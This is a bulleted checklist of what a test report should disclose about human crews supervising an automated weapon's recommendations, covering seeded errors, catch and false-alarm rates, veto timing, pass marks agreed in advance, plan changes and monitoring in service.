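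- **The supervisors:** how many crews took part, how the testers chose them, what training they had, and how long they had used the weapon beforehand.
- **Their job:** whether they approved each action or monitored the weapon, what other tasks they had, and how long each watch lasted.
- **The errors:** how many recommendations the crews saw, how many were wrong, and how many of those the testers had seeded.
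- **The prevalence:** the rate of errors in the test, the rate expected in service, and the evidence for that expectation.
- **The types of error:** where the seeded errors came from, how many there were of each type, and what clues the crews had.
- **The catch rate:** errors caught out of errors shown, for each type and for the mix expected in service, with a lower confidence limit.
- **First errors:** the catch rate for the first error each crew met, separate from later ones.
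- **Differences between crews:** each crew's results, and how many independent errors the whole test was worth.
- **The false-alarm rate:** correct actions stopped out of all correct actions, and the share of vetoes that would be right at the prevalence expected in service.
- **Timing:** the shortest and typical times available for a veto, how many vetoes came too late, and by how many seconds.
- **Missed attackers:** real threats for which the weapon made no recommendation, and how many of them the supervisor noticed.
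- **The pass mark:** the catch rate and false-alarm rate that the testers agreed to require before the test, and who agreed to them.
- **Changes to the plan:** the rule for ending the test, and any errors, crews or missions that the testers added or left out after it began.
- **Borrowed evidence:** any earlier results that the analysts pooled with this test, and the result without them.
- **Limits:** how the test differed from war, which software version the crews used, and which changes to it would require a new test.
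- **Monitoring:** what the weapon will record in service, and who will decide which of its recommendations were wrong.
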